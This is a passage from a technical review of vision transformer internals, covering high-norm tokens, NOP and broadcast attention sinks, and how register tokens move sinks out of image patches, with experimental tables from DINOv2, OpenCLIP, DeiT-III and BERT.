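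Wang and colleagues compared *u*₁ with the average direction of high-norm tokens in 500 images. The two directions were very close after layer 20, even though *u*₁ was computed without images. They also capped the singular values of the original model's weights, which reduced both the number of high-norm tokens and their norms. Large singular values therefore help produce the high norms, though setting the cap too low also appeared to damage the features.

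The calculation doesn't identify which patches will have high norms. All patches pass through the same weights, so the difference must come from the tokens, in particular from how far each one already points along *v*₁. The calculation also assumes a single token, so it leaves out how other patches affect this initial alignment.

### Repairing a finished model

Wang and colleagues used the predicted direction to repair DINOv2-Giant. They flag tokens that are unusually well aligned with it and train the model to make each one resemble a weighted average of its neighbours. They train only the singular values of the weight matrices, excluding the query and key maps, in the ten layers leading up to the first one with defects. Training used 30,000 images and took about six hours on one V100 GPU.

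| Test | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, linear probe (%) | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| ADE20K segmentation, linear probe (%) | 48.8 | 51.1 |
| VOC2012 segmentation without labels (%) | 55.8 | 62.9 |
| Depth error, linear probe (lower is better) | 0.370 | 0.337 |
| Depth error, larger decoder (lower is better) | 0.242 | 0.249 |

The repair improved performance mainly on dense tasks with simple decoders. The restrictions on training were essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the singular values and biases of all linear layers, nearest-neighbour classification accuracy fell from 83.5% to 6.6%.

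The successful repair doesn't necessarily contradict the large loss that Jiang and colleagues saw when they switched off the register neurons, because the repair let the other weights in those layers adapt and the models were different. The repaired DINOv2 may supply the constant in another way, but these benchmark scores can't show whether it does.

### How the accounts fit together

The three accounts explain different steps. Register neurons determine where the high norm appears, the singular vectors predict its direction, and massive activations explain how it can act as a constant in attention. According to all three, the dominant part of a high-norm token comes from the weights and hardly depends on the image.

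Register neurons are also directly linked to massive activations. Jiang and colleagues found that the output vectors of four register neurons in layer 5 of OpenCLIP have unusually large weights at the same few positions, including 408 and 579, while those of random neurons do not. When such a neuron is very active, it enlarges the same entries in every image. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar match in language models, where the output weights of one MLP already have the same pattern as the massive activations.

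Research on language models also suggests how the singular vectors and the neurons might be connected. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) fed one LLaMA2-7B MLP each of its input directions *v<sub>k</sub>* separately. Only *v*₁ produced an output with a very high norm. Tokens that were about to gain a high norm had a large component along *v*₁, while the same words in the next position usually had a much smaller one. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that this model's MLP multiplies two functions of the token, so its output grows with the square of that component. DINOv2-Giant's MLPs also multiply two such functions, but the simpler MLP of ViT-B/16 doesn't, so squaring can't be the general cause.

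Accounts differ on how suddenly the norm rises. Wang and colleagues describe a gradual rise through the layers of DINOv2, unlike the abrupt jump in language models. Jiang and colleagues found a jump at a single MLP in DINOv2-Large. Both could be right, because Wang and colleagues based their description on DINOv2-Giant, which is much deeper.

### What remains unexplained

Why particular patches become high-norm tokens is only partly understood. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* describes a competition between patches in CLIP ViT-L/14. In layers 9 and 10, several patches have slightly larger activations than the rest, and the value vector of each tends to counteract the tokens of the others. The MLPs widen the differences, and by layer 12 only a few patches have very high norms. Masking these patches causes others to take their place in a roughly fixed order, but this doesn't explain why some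 patches have larger activations to begin with.

Sun and colleagues suggest that language models store constants in tokens with little meaning because overwriting them loses little information. The same reasoning would favour plain background patches, but it doesn't explain how the early neurons come to respond to such a patch, or why they respond to one piece of sky rather than another.

None of the accounts explains why some training methods, such as DINO's, avoid the effect either. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the source of the raised norms an open question. Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in the Base and Large versions of MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. One entry was large in every token of MAE-Large, so that model may supply a constant in a different way. The large entries may instead be on [CLS], as *Understanding the Importance of Massive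 Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found in a small ViT, in which case a model can have massive activations without any high-norm patches.

Restricting each token to attend only to earlier ones can't be the whole explanation for high-norm tokens, because many vision transformers develop them without this restriction. Wang and colleagues suspect that high norms in language models depend on the restriction, since BERT and similar models that lack it don't have high norms. A need for a constant in attention doesn't explain every case either. *Norm or Direction?* found high norms in the background of VMamba, which has no ordinary attention, and they persisted after retraining without its main mechanism for mixing tokens. VMamba's high-norm tokens may be a different phenomenon, however, because they haven't been shown to act as sinks or constants. *Vision Transformers Need More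 Than Registers* (2026) argues instead that image-level training objectives encourage models to spread information about objects into the background.

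## Do attention sinks carry information or let a head do nothing?

Attention sinks can do either, depending on the head. Some have value vectors close to zero, so a head that directs its attention to them adds almost nothing to the tokens. Others add a sizeable vector to many tokens. But in the pretrained vision transformers where researchers have tested this second type, the added vector is nearly the same for every image, so it can't carry much information about the image.

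### Why a bright column is ambiguous

When many tokens attend to the same token, that token's column in the attention matrix is bright. The softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to 1, even when there is nothing useful to attend to, so the column looks the same whether the token supplies useful information or just receives weight with little effect on the output.

Fesser and colleagues therefore classify sinks by what they add to the tokens that attend to them. A NOP sink (named after "no operation", a processor instruction that does nothing) has a value vector near zero, so tokens that attend to it pass through the residual connection almost unchanged. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary size, which the head adds to every token that attends to the sink.

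A head needs a special token for doing nothing because all tokens that attend to a given token receive the same value vector. The head can't set that vector to zero for some of them and not for others. To update some tokens and leave others unchanged, it needs a token whose value is always near zero, and a way to direct attention to that token only from those it should leave unchanged.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this argument for a task in which each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding a fixed first token, and at every other position it must output zero. Any one-layer softmax model that does this accurately enough must almost always put nearly all of its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. If it gave an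 ordinary token substantial weight at one of those positions, that token's value would have to be close to zero, and the model could not then recover the token's content at the trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must have such a sink at some position.

A model that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the same task without attending to the first token. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one. The theorem covers models in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so it doesn't prove that vision transformers need sinks. But their heads have the same two constraints: the weights sum to one, and a token's value vector is the same for every token that attends to it.

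### Early evidence that heads learn to do nothing

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, reached this explanation while trying to store a network's numbers in 8 bits. Doing so reduces the memory and computation the network needs, but a few extreme activations widen the range that the 8 bits must cover, so ordinary values are rounded too coarsely. In a BERT model, more than 97% of the extreme activations were at [SEP], full stops and commas. In the head most closely linked to these activations, tokens often gave nearly all their attention to the same separators, whose value vectors were small.

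A ViT-S/16 showed a similar pattern. Its extreme values were mostly on uninformative patches, such as background, and a head in the next layer gave those patches most of its attention. Their value vectors were clearly shorter than those of other patches, but not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues thought the model might have been too small, or trained too briefly, to learn a complete no-op. It is also possible that the head's role was to add a small shared vector.

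Their explanation links this behaviour to the extreme activations. For one token to get 99% of the attention when 196 others have equal scores, its score must be 9.9 higher than theirs. For 99.9% the gap is 12.2, and no finite gap gives 100%. LayerNorm limits the size of what enters attention, so the preceding MLP has to produce a very large output to create the gap. Because the other weights never reach zero, training keeps widening the gap.

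To test this, Bondarenko and colleagues trained models with a clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly and then cuts them off at 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big),\qquad \gamma\le 0,\quad \zeta\ge 1$$

With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over BERT's 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.008, so it outputs nothing and needs no sink. This setting reduced BERT's largest activation from 735 to 20. Clipping only at the top, with γ = 0 and ζ = 1.03, left it at 741, so the exact zeros caused the reduction.

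The table gives the main results for three models, including OPT, a small language model. Accuracy is better when higher, and perplexity when lower.

| Model and softmax | Performance | Largest activation | Performance in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, standard | 80.75% accuracy | 359 | 69.24% accuracy |
| ViT-S/16, clipped | 80.89% accuracy | 74 | 79.77% accuracy |
| BERT, standard | 4.49 perplexity | 735 | 1,294 perplexity |
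| BERT, clipped | 4.39 perplexity | 22 | 4.52 perplexity |
| OPT, standard | 15.84 perplexity | 340 | 21.18 perplexity |
| OPT, clipped | 16.29 perplexity | 63 | 37.20 perplexity |

Bondarenko and colleagues couldn't explain why clipping made OPT worse. Gates that let heads switch themselves off worked in all three models.

These results concern extreme activations more than sinks. Su and colleagues cite more direct evidence from language models, where adding 1 to the softmax's denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one, reduced the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%. They also list questions the do-nothing explanation doesn't answer, including how the value vectors of sinks become small during training. One proposal is a feedback loop in which heavy attention to a token pushes its value towards zero, and the small value then lets the token receive more attention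 with little effect on the head's output.

### How small a NOP sink's value must be

Fesser and colleagues derive a limit on the value vector of a NOP sink by splitting the attention sum into two parts, the sink *s* and everything else:

$$o_i=A_{is}v_s+r_i,\qquad r_i=\sum_{j\neq s}A_{ij}v_j$$

Suppose that token *i* gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention. The other tokens then share at most ε, so the length of *r<sub>i</sub>* is at most ε*V*<sub>max</sub>, where *V*<sub>max</sub> is the length of the longest value vector among them. If the head adds almost nothing, its output *o<sub>i</sub>* has a length of at most some small δ. Rearranging the sum gives

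$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert\;\le\;\lVert A_{is}v_s\rVert=\lVert o_i-r_i\rVert\;\le\;\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}$$

and therefore

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.02 and *V*<sub>max</sub> = 1, the sink's value vector has a length of at most 0.12 / 0.9 ≈ 0.133. For a perfect sink, with ε = 0, the limit is δ.

The limit is informative only for strong sinks. If tokens give the sink half of their attention, the same calculation allows a length of 1.04, which is no restriction. A head can then also produce a near-zero output if a sink value of ordinary size cancels what the other tokens contribute. This is harder to arrange because every attending token receives the same sink value but a different mixture of the other tokens' values, so the sink can cancel only what those mixtures have in common.

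Partial cancellation seems to occur in language models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vectors tend to point against those of the other tokens. They argue that sinks actively suppress the small contributions that accumulate from many weakly attended tokens. A NOP sink's value vector may be short but still useful for this, because at ε = 0.1 the other tokens contribute at most 0.1, which a sink value vector of length 0.11 is enough to cancel.

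The head also needs a way to send only certain tokens to the sink. In the simplest construction that Fesser and colleagues give, the sink's score for token *i* is

$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_s}{\sqrt d}=\frac{\lambda_i\,\sigma\,\rho}{\sqrt d}$$

where λ<sub>*i*</sub> measures how strongly token *i* shows the feature that should switch the head off, σ is the largest singular value of the combined query and key maps, and ρ is the length of the sink's token vector. With *d* = 64, a score of 9.9 requires the three factors to multiply to about 79. Training can get there by enlarging σ or by making the sink's vector very long, and Fesser and colleagues suggest that the second option could explain massive activations.

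This construction leaves out LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, a high-norm token doesn't automatically get a longer key, but the key map can still use the token's fixed direction to give it a high score.

### What a broadcast sink adds

If each token *i* places nearly all its attention, at least 1 − ε, on a broadcast sink *s*, it receives roughly *A<sub>is</sub>v<sub>s</sub>*, where *A<sub>is</sub>* is its attention weight on the sink and *v<sub>s</sub>* is the sink's value vector. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 on the sink and *v<sub>s</sub>* is (2, −1), the sink contributes (1.80, −0.90), (1.90, −0.95) and (2.00, −1.00) to their outputs. These are all multiples of *v<sub>s</sub>*, so the matrix with these vectors as rows has rank one. The other tokens change each row by at most ε*V*<sub>max</sub>, where *V*<sub>max</sub> is the largest norm of any value vector.

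In a real head the rank is never exactly one, so Fesser and colleagues measure the stable rank of the update matrix *U*:

$$\mathrm{sr}(U)=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The σ<sub>*k*</sub> are the singular values of *U*, with σ₁ the largest. The stable rank is 1 if every row is a multiple of the same vector, and it grows as tokens receive more varied updates. A stable rank near 1 and a value vector of ordinary length together indicate a broadcast sink. Neither measurement shows that the vector depends on the image, because adding the same vector in every image also gives a stable rank of 1.

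Adding a shared vector might seem to make all tokens alike, but it leaves the differences between them intact. If every token receives exactly *v<sub>s</sub>*, their mean $\bar x$ moves by the same amount:

$$(x_i+v_s)-(\bar x+v_s)=x_i-\bar x$$

For example, adding (10, 10) to the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (11, 10) and (10, 11). Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.995, but the difference between them is still (1, −1). If tokens put different weights on the sink, the differences between them change slightly along *v<sub>s</sub>*. So a rank-one update is not evidence that the token representations have collapsed into one.

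### A small model that learns to do nothing

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks to see whether both types of sink arise when a task calls for them. The first task, conditional damping, uses a single attention head and sequences of 32 random tokens, each a vector with 64 entries. The head should output zero for any token that points towards a fixed direction, and the token's own content otherwise.

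In the trained models, tokens that needed a zero output consistently attended to a sink, a single position whose value vector had shrunk almost to nothing. None of the models learned to cancel the other tokens' values instead. The combined query and key maps had one dominant singular value, which was absent in a control model trained with almost no tokens to damp. Sinks formed fastest when about half of the tokens needed damping, and they also formed when the task required only partial damping.

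A closely related version of the task allowed a test of cause and effect. Some tokens had to pass through unchanged, while the head had to cancel the rest by adding an active update. Tokens in the first group gave 99.29% of their attention to the sink, and those in the second gave it 1.22%. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063 after the output map, compared with 7.872 for other tokens. Fesser and colleagues then changed either the sink's value or the attention to it:

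| Change | Task error | Change in output, tokens to leave alone | Change in output, tokens to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Use the sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Remove attention to the sink | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

Inserting an ordinary value at the sink caused a large error, so the weights on the sink could transmit information. The output was normally near zero only because the sink's own value was near zero. The swap between sequences is less informative, because the sink starts out the same in every sequence and cannot change in a one-layer model.

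The last row shows the problem with masking [CLS] or a sink patch. This sink contributed almost nothing, but removing the attention to it raised the error more than sevenfold because that attention moved to tokens with ordinary values.

The task is artificial in that the sink's position had its own learned offset, which made it easy to single out. The results show that a head can learn to do nothing by using a sink, but not why a patch of sky would become one.

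### A small model that learns to broadcast

In the second task, a two-layer model has to find the token that points furthest along a fixed direction *u* and add a rotated copy of it to every token:

$$j^*=\arg\max_j\,(x_j\cdot u),\qquad y_i=x_i+x_{j^*}R$$

*R* is a fixed rotation. The source changes from sequence to sequence, so the model can't solve the task with a constant.

In the trained model, tokens gave the correct source 93% of their attention on average in layer 1 and 97% in layer 2. The two layers looked like the same kind of hub, but changing them had different effects on the error:

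| Change | Error when made in layer 1 | Error when made in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set the source's value to zero | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Set another token's value to zero | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| Remove attention to the source | 0.589 | 2.269 |
| Use the source's value from another sequence | 0.102 | 1.949 |

The source matters in both layers, but swapping its value between sequences has a large effect only in layer 2. Fesser and colleagues also tested whether the swap transferred the right content by measuring the output's error against what would be correct if the second sequence's source were copied into the first. In layer 2, the swap reduced this error from 1.914 to 0.230. Inserting the value of an ordinary token from the second sequence instead raised it to 2.123, so the improvement depended on using the correct source's value.

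The same swap in layer 1 reduced that error only slightly, to 1.868. Layer 1 is therefore necessary, but its source value doesn't carry the content that the model copies to every token. Fesser and colleagues also describe a solution in which layer 1 did the broadcasting and tokens in layer 2 mostly attended to themselves, so the task doesn't determine each layer's role.

### Which type occurs in pretrained models

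Fesser and colleagues found both near-null and broadcast sinks in pretrained vision transformers, often within the same model, though only in a few heads. Near-null sinks, whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length for the head, occurred mainly in the early to middle layers. Broadcast sinks were more common in deeper layers. Register tokens can act as either type.

[CLS] is the main sink in the early layers of several of these models, so part of its high centrality there probably comes from heads that are doing nothing.

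The two types are the ends of a range. Fesser and colleagues counted a sink in a ViT-L they had trained whenever at least 90% of the tokens in a head gave at least half of their attention to the same token. They called a sink NOP-like if its value vector was at most 0.2 times the average length of the others in that head, and broadcast-like if it was at least 0.5 times that length. Across 1,984 images, they found an average of 0.45 sinks per image, of which 0.25 were NOP-like and 0.09 were broadcast-like. About a quarter therefore fell between the two thresholds.

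The counts also depend heavily on how a sink is defined, so they are hard to interpret without the threshold. Both averages dropped to 0.02 when every token, rather than 90% of tokens, had to give the sink at least half of its attention. Even the 90% rule found fewer than one sink per image across the 368 heads it covered. This model was trained only briefly, however, and sinks are far more frequent in some heads of DINOv2.

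### What happens when the sinks' values change

Short value vectors and low-rank updates are only indirect evidence of what a sink does. To test a sink's effect, Fesser and colleagues altered sinks in pretrained models in the same five ways and measured how much the final-layer patch representations changed.

| Change to the sink | Effect for a NOP sink | Effect for a broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
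| Set its value to zero | Small | Large |
| Use the head's average sink value | Small | Much smaller than with an ordinary value |
| Use a sink value from another image | Small | Much smaller than with an ordinary value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large | Large |
| Remove attention to it | Large | Large |

Only setting the value to zero clearly separates the two types of sink. This removes almost nothing from a NOP sink's output, but a broadcast sink normally adds something that later layers depend on. Removing attention disrupts both types, as in the damping task.

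Removing a sink does less harm if the model has another one to use. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* removed visual sinks from models that process images and text together. In the models without limits on how far back tokens can attend, the freed attention went to a sink in the text instead of to the object in question, and the answers stayed nearly the same. This is consistent with the heads using sinks mainly as a place for unused attention.

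### Do broadcast sinks distribute information about the image?

The most important evidence on whether sinks are hubs comes from swapping sink values between images. If a broadcast sink gathered information about an image and sent it to the patches, a value from another image should send the wrong information, as it did in layer 2 of the copying task. In the pretrained models, the swapped value worked almost as well as the original. Fesser and colleagues conclude that these sinks add largely the same thing to every image, at least in the heads they tested.

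This kind of broadcast sink acts like a constant bias, which is also how Sun and colleagues interpreted massive activations. They split the attention output of LLaMA2-7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly identical for every token in a sentence and very similar across inputs.

A constant can still be useful. Its direction may be fixed, but the amount each token receives is proportional to the attention that token gives the sink. If background patches attend to the sink and object patches attend to one another, only the background patches receive much of the constant, and later layers could use it as a label. The label would carry information about the patch that received it, not about the rest of the image.

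The result also fits with OpenCLIP keeping its accuracy when a constant key and value replaced its high-norm patches. These patches may collect image information but mainly supply a constant.

The swap experiment doesn't rule out that sinks pass on some information about the image. Swapping sink values had a much smaller effect than an ordinary value did, but the effect wasn't necessarily zero, and a small difference between sink values could still matter for the task. Because the experiment measured changes in the patches, it could also miss information that a sink sends mainly to [CLS].

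Tokens that don't qualify as sinks can also spread information about the image, as object patches seem to do in the ViT that learned to count shapes. A patch that only a tenth of the others attend to isn't counted as a sink, even if it gives them important information.

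## What do register tokens change, and what do they leave in place?

Register tokens are extra learned tokens that can take on the high norms that would otherwise appear in patch tokens. Training with them removes the high-norm tokens from the image. This slightly improves results on some dense tasks and greatly improves one method of finding objects, but hardly changes image classification. The attention sinks remain, but they move from the patches and [CLS] to the registers, and most of them still add almost nothing to the tokens that attend to them.

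### How registers work

Darcet and colleagues proposed registers after finding high-norm patches in DINOv2. They hypothesised that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. They considered this behaviour harmful only because it takes place in patch tokens, which then lose the local content that dense tasks need.

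The remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, to the sequence right after the patch embedding. Each register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, as [CLS] does, and passes through every layer with the other tokens. At the end, the model discards the registers and outputs only the [CLS] and patch tokens. Because nothing uses a register's final state, training shapes registers only through their effect on the other tokens.

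Four registers increase the number of arithmetic operations by less than 2%, and 16 increase it by up to 6%. Registers add almost no parameters, because each is a single vector.

### Memory tokens in a translation model

The method comes from work on text. In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) argued that a transformer blurs global information by storing it in the same vectors as information about individual words. They put learned memory tokens at the start of the input to a German-to-English translation model. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 24.65 to 25.07 with ten memory tokens and to 25.58 with twenty.

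The trained models depended heavily on these tokens. Removing them cut the score from 25.07 to 11.75 in the ten-token model and from 25.58 to 3.87 in the twenty-token model. Adding tokens also hurt the ten-token model, which scored only 7.87 when it ran with thirty. As with removing any sink, these drops don't prove that the tokens stored facts about the sentence.

Burtsev and colleagues also tested whether memory tokens could be the only hubs. A small model in which words could exchange information only through ten memory tokens scored 11.20, compared with 19.01 for an ordinary transformer. Using twenty memory tokens didn't help (10.41), so the problem may have been that the model was hard to train, as it had twice as many encoder layers.

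*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes memory tokens and registers as the same mechanism, but their purposes differ. Burtsev and colleagues meant memory tokens to give the model a new ability. Darcet and colleagues argue that vision transformers already have this ability and that registers only move it out of the patches.

### Training with and without registers

Darcet and colleagues trained three models with and without four registers: DeiT-III and OpenCLIP at Base size, and DINOv2 at Large size. With registers, none of the three had high-norm patches at its output. The table shows how well linear probes performed on the frozen features. The segmentation score is mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

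| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 |
| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 |

DINOv2 improved on all three tasks, OpenCLIP improved only in depth estimation, and DeiT-III stayed about the same. Darcet and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

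Register tokens had a much larger effect on LOST, the method that locates objects without labels. The scores are the percentage of images in which it located an object correctly.

| Model | VOC 2007, no registers | VOC 2007, registers | VOC 2012, no registers | VOC 2012, registers | COCO 20k, no registers | COCO 20k, registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 32.7 | 10.7 | 25.1 |
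| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 | 44.3 | 42.0 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 | 40.2 | 60.0 | 26.9 | 42.0 |

LOST's method probably explains the difference between the two tables. It links every pair of patches whose features have positive similarity, takes the patch with the fewest links as its starting point, and expands from there. A single high-norm patch in the background can become the starting point and spoil the result for the whole image. In segmentation, the same patch affects little more than its own small area.

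OpenCLIP is the exception because LOST compared its patches by their value vectors, and the model's value projection already filters out the high-norm tokens. Registers therefore had little to fix, though this doesn't explain why the scores fell by 1.7 to 3.1 points. Registers also only partly closed the gap between DINOv2 and its predecessor, DINO, which still scored higher with LOST on VOC 2007, at 61.9%.

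### How many registers a model needs

Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2-Large with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers to choose how many to use. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from the attention maps, and it brought most of the improvement on dense tasks. ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers. They used four in their other experiments.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the four registers of a trained DINOv2-Large do different things. They built one artificial register by taking, for each entry of the vector, the value with the largest magnitude among the four. They compared what this register added to the other tokens through attention with what the original four had added. The cosine similarity was 0.834, so they conclude that the main role of registers may be to hold large activations.

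That leaves a good deal unexplained. At a cosine of 0.834, the part of one vector that is perpendicular to the other is still 55% of its length:

$$\sqrt{1-0.834^2}\approx 0.55$$

The four registers may therefore supply more than one large constant. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that other mechanisms may be involved.

### Registers without retraining

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether a test-time register could have the same effect as trained registers. They append a vector of zeros to the sequence and move the activations of the register neurons to it, leaving all the weights unchanged. The table compares this method with the released DINOv2-Large models, one trained without registers and one with four.

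| Test | No registers | Four trained registers | One test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| LOST, VOC 2007 (%) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| LOST, COCO 20k (%) | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

The model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so its 0.4-point lead on ImageNet may not come from the registers. The first and last columns give a better comparison because the two models have the same weights. Moving the high norms out of the image tokens raised the segmentation score by 0.9 points and the VOC 2007 score by 21.6.

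A test-time register also takes over the information held in the high-norm patches. A linear probe predicted the ImageNet class from the register with 84.5% accuracy, the same as from a high-norm patch and slightly better than from a trained register (83.1%). Starting the register from random numbers or from the average patch instead of zeros made almost no difference. Spreading the activations over several registers also made little difference. With five registers, the combined contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.985 to that of a single register.

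Adding a test-time register to OpenCLIP changed its results little. The segmentation score rose from 40.2 to 40.3 and the VOC 2007 score from 30.8 to 30.9. Trained registers also had a small effect on that model. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which answers questions about images, the average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

DINOv2-Large, at least, can therefore produce clean patch features without being trained with registers. But the method works only because ordinary training already produces register neurons whose activations can be moved, and someone has to find those neurons in each model.

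Adding blank registers to a finished model and training it further may not be enough to move the attention sinks out of the image patches. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot controller whose image encoder, a SigLIP model, received eight new registers for each camera. Early in the next training run, the registers had barely changed and the sinks were still in the same patches. The developers then moved the sinks by hand, initializing the registers with the position embeddings of the patches that attracted the most attention and replacing those patches' own position embeddings with averages. The observation comes from early in a single run, so the registers might have taken over eventually.

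### Which models have high-norm tokens?

If registers work by removing high-norm outlier patches, they should matter most in models that have such patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues compared a wide range of models in March 2026, but their top-2% rule can't show whether a model has outliers.

Two hypothetical models each produce 1,000 patch tokens. In model A, all norms lie between 45 and 55. In model B, 980 norms lie in that range and 20 are near 430. The rule flags 20 tokens in each model, although the flagged tokens in model A have norms only about 10% above average. If model B had 50 tokens with norms near 430, the rule would still flag only 20 and classify the other 30 as ordinary.

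The shape of the whole distribution is more informative, and Baxevanakis and colleagues plot it for several models.

| Model | Distribution of norms at the output | Separate high-norm group? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-Base | A large group with low norms and a small one with high norms | Yes |
| DeiT-III Small | Mostly 200 to 900, with a tail up to 1,400 | No clear gap |
| DINOv2-Base | Narrow and symmetrical | No |
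| PVTv2, smallest size | One group | No |
| PVTv2, larger sizes | Two groups | Yes |

Measuring norms at the output can miss high-norm tokens that exist only in earlier layers. Jiang and colleagues found that the highest patch norm in DINOv2-Large drops in the last layer, which makes high-norm tokens hard to distinguish there, so they identified them one layer earlier. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms at the output, which could be why they saw patches in DINOv2-Large that dominated the attention of [CLS] without having unusually high norms.

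A patch may also act as a sink without ever having a high norm. In the last layer of DINOv2-Small, which has no separate high-norm group, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches with unusually long keys but unusually short value vectors, as expected of a NOP sink. They looked at only five images and didn't test what these patches do.

### Which models gain from registers?

Baxevanakis and colleagues tested registers only in DINOv2, because no other model in their study had a released version with them. All four sizes of DINOv2 classified ImageNet images slightly better with registers.

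| DINOv2 size | Separate high-norm group? | Without registers (%) | With registers (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 81.15 | 81.65 | 0.50 |
| Base | No | 84.33 | 84.71 | 0.38 |
| Large | Yes | 86.12 | 86.80 | 0.68 |
| Giant | Yes | 86.90 | 87.29 | 0.39 |

The gains are about as large in the two sizes without high-norm tokens as in the two with them, so removing such tokens can't fully explain them. Registers may also help with sinks that don't show up as high norms, or the differences may come from separate training runs. The smaller models learn from DINOv2-Giant, as *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) explains, so a slightly better Giant could have improved them too.

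Classifiers gain little from reading the registers directly. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained new classifiers on different combinations of the output tokens:

| Input to the classifier | Small (%) | Base (%) | Large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] and patch average | 82.28 | 85.07 | 86.62 |
| [CLS], patch average and registers | 82.12 | 84.92 | 86.74 |
| Patch average and registers | 81.60 | 83.44 | 86.58 |

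Adding the registers changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Any class information they hold seems to overlap with what [CLS] and the patches already provide.

It is still largely unclear whether OpenCLIP, DeiT-III and other model families need registers. Darcet and colleagues' results suggest that it depends on the task, since registers more than doubled DeiT-III's object discovery scores but did not improve its classification accuracy.

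### What moves into the registers

Darcet and colleagues tested whether registers take over the role of high-norm patches. In DINOv2 with four registers, every token with a very high norm was a register. They also trained probes to recognise aircraft models from single tokens, with and without one register.

| Token | Without a register (%) | With one register (%) |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 84.6 | 85.2 |
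| Ordinary patch | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| High-norm patch | 73.3 | – |
| Register | – | 71.1 |

The register holds almost as much information about the aircraft as the high-norm patches did, and the amount in the other tokens hardly changes. Registers repair the few patches that would have had high norms, but ordinary patches hold about as much local information as before. A probe predicted the position of ordinary patches with 66.3% accuracy in a model without registers and 65.8% in one with four, and the error in reconstructing their pixels went from 15.9 to 16.0.

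In the last layer, each register attends to a wide area of the image, much as [CLS] does. One of them attends more to the borders, and in some images different registers attend to different objects. The model discards the registers after this layer, so only information they collected in earlier layers can reach [CLS] or the patches and affect the output.

Fesser and colleagues tracked attention sinks in DINOv2-Giant with four registers. The registers received most of the sink attention that would otherwise go to patches and [CLS]. Ranking tokens by incoming attention would therefore put registers first in many layers where [CLS] or a patch would otherwise come first.

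The sinks were still of the same two types. Most register sinks had the very short value vectors of NOP sinks, and a smaller group looked like broadcast sinks. Fesser and colleagues conclude that registers move sinks rather than remove them. A register is still a token in the sequence, so a head can use it as a sink just as it can use a patch.

This fits Parodi and colleagues' finding that swapping registers between images changes little. Their models seem to depend far more on the registers' attention and the content that stays the same across images than on the registers' information about a particular image.

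### Why moving the sinks still helps

If the same kinds of sink persist, the benefit must come largely from where the sinks are. In a well-controlled test, Fesser and colleagues trained ViT-L models on ImageNet with LeJEPA, a method that learns without labels, using three random seeds for each design. Average ImageNet accuracy was 69.4% without registers and 69.3% with four, but segmentation was clearly better with registers.

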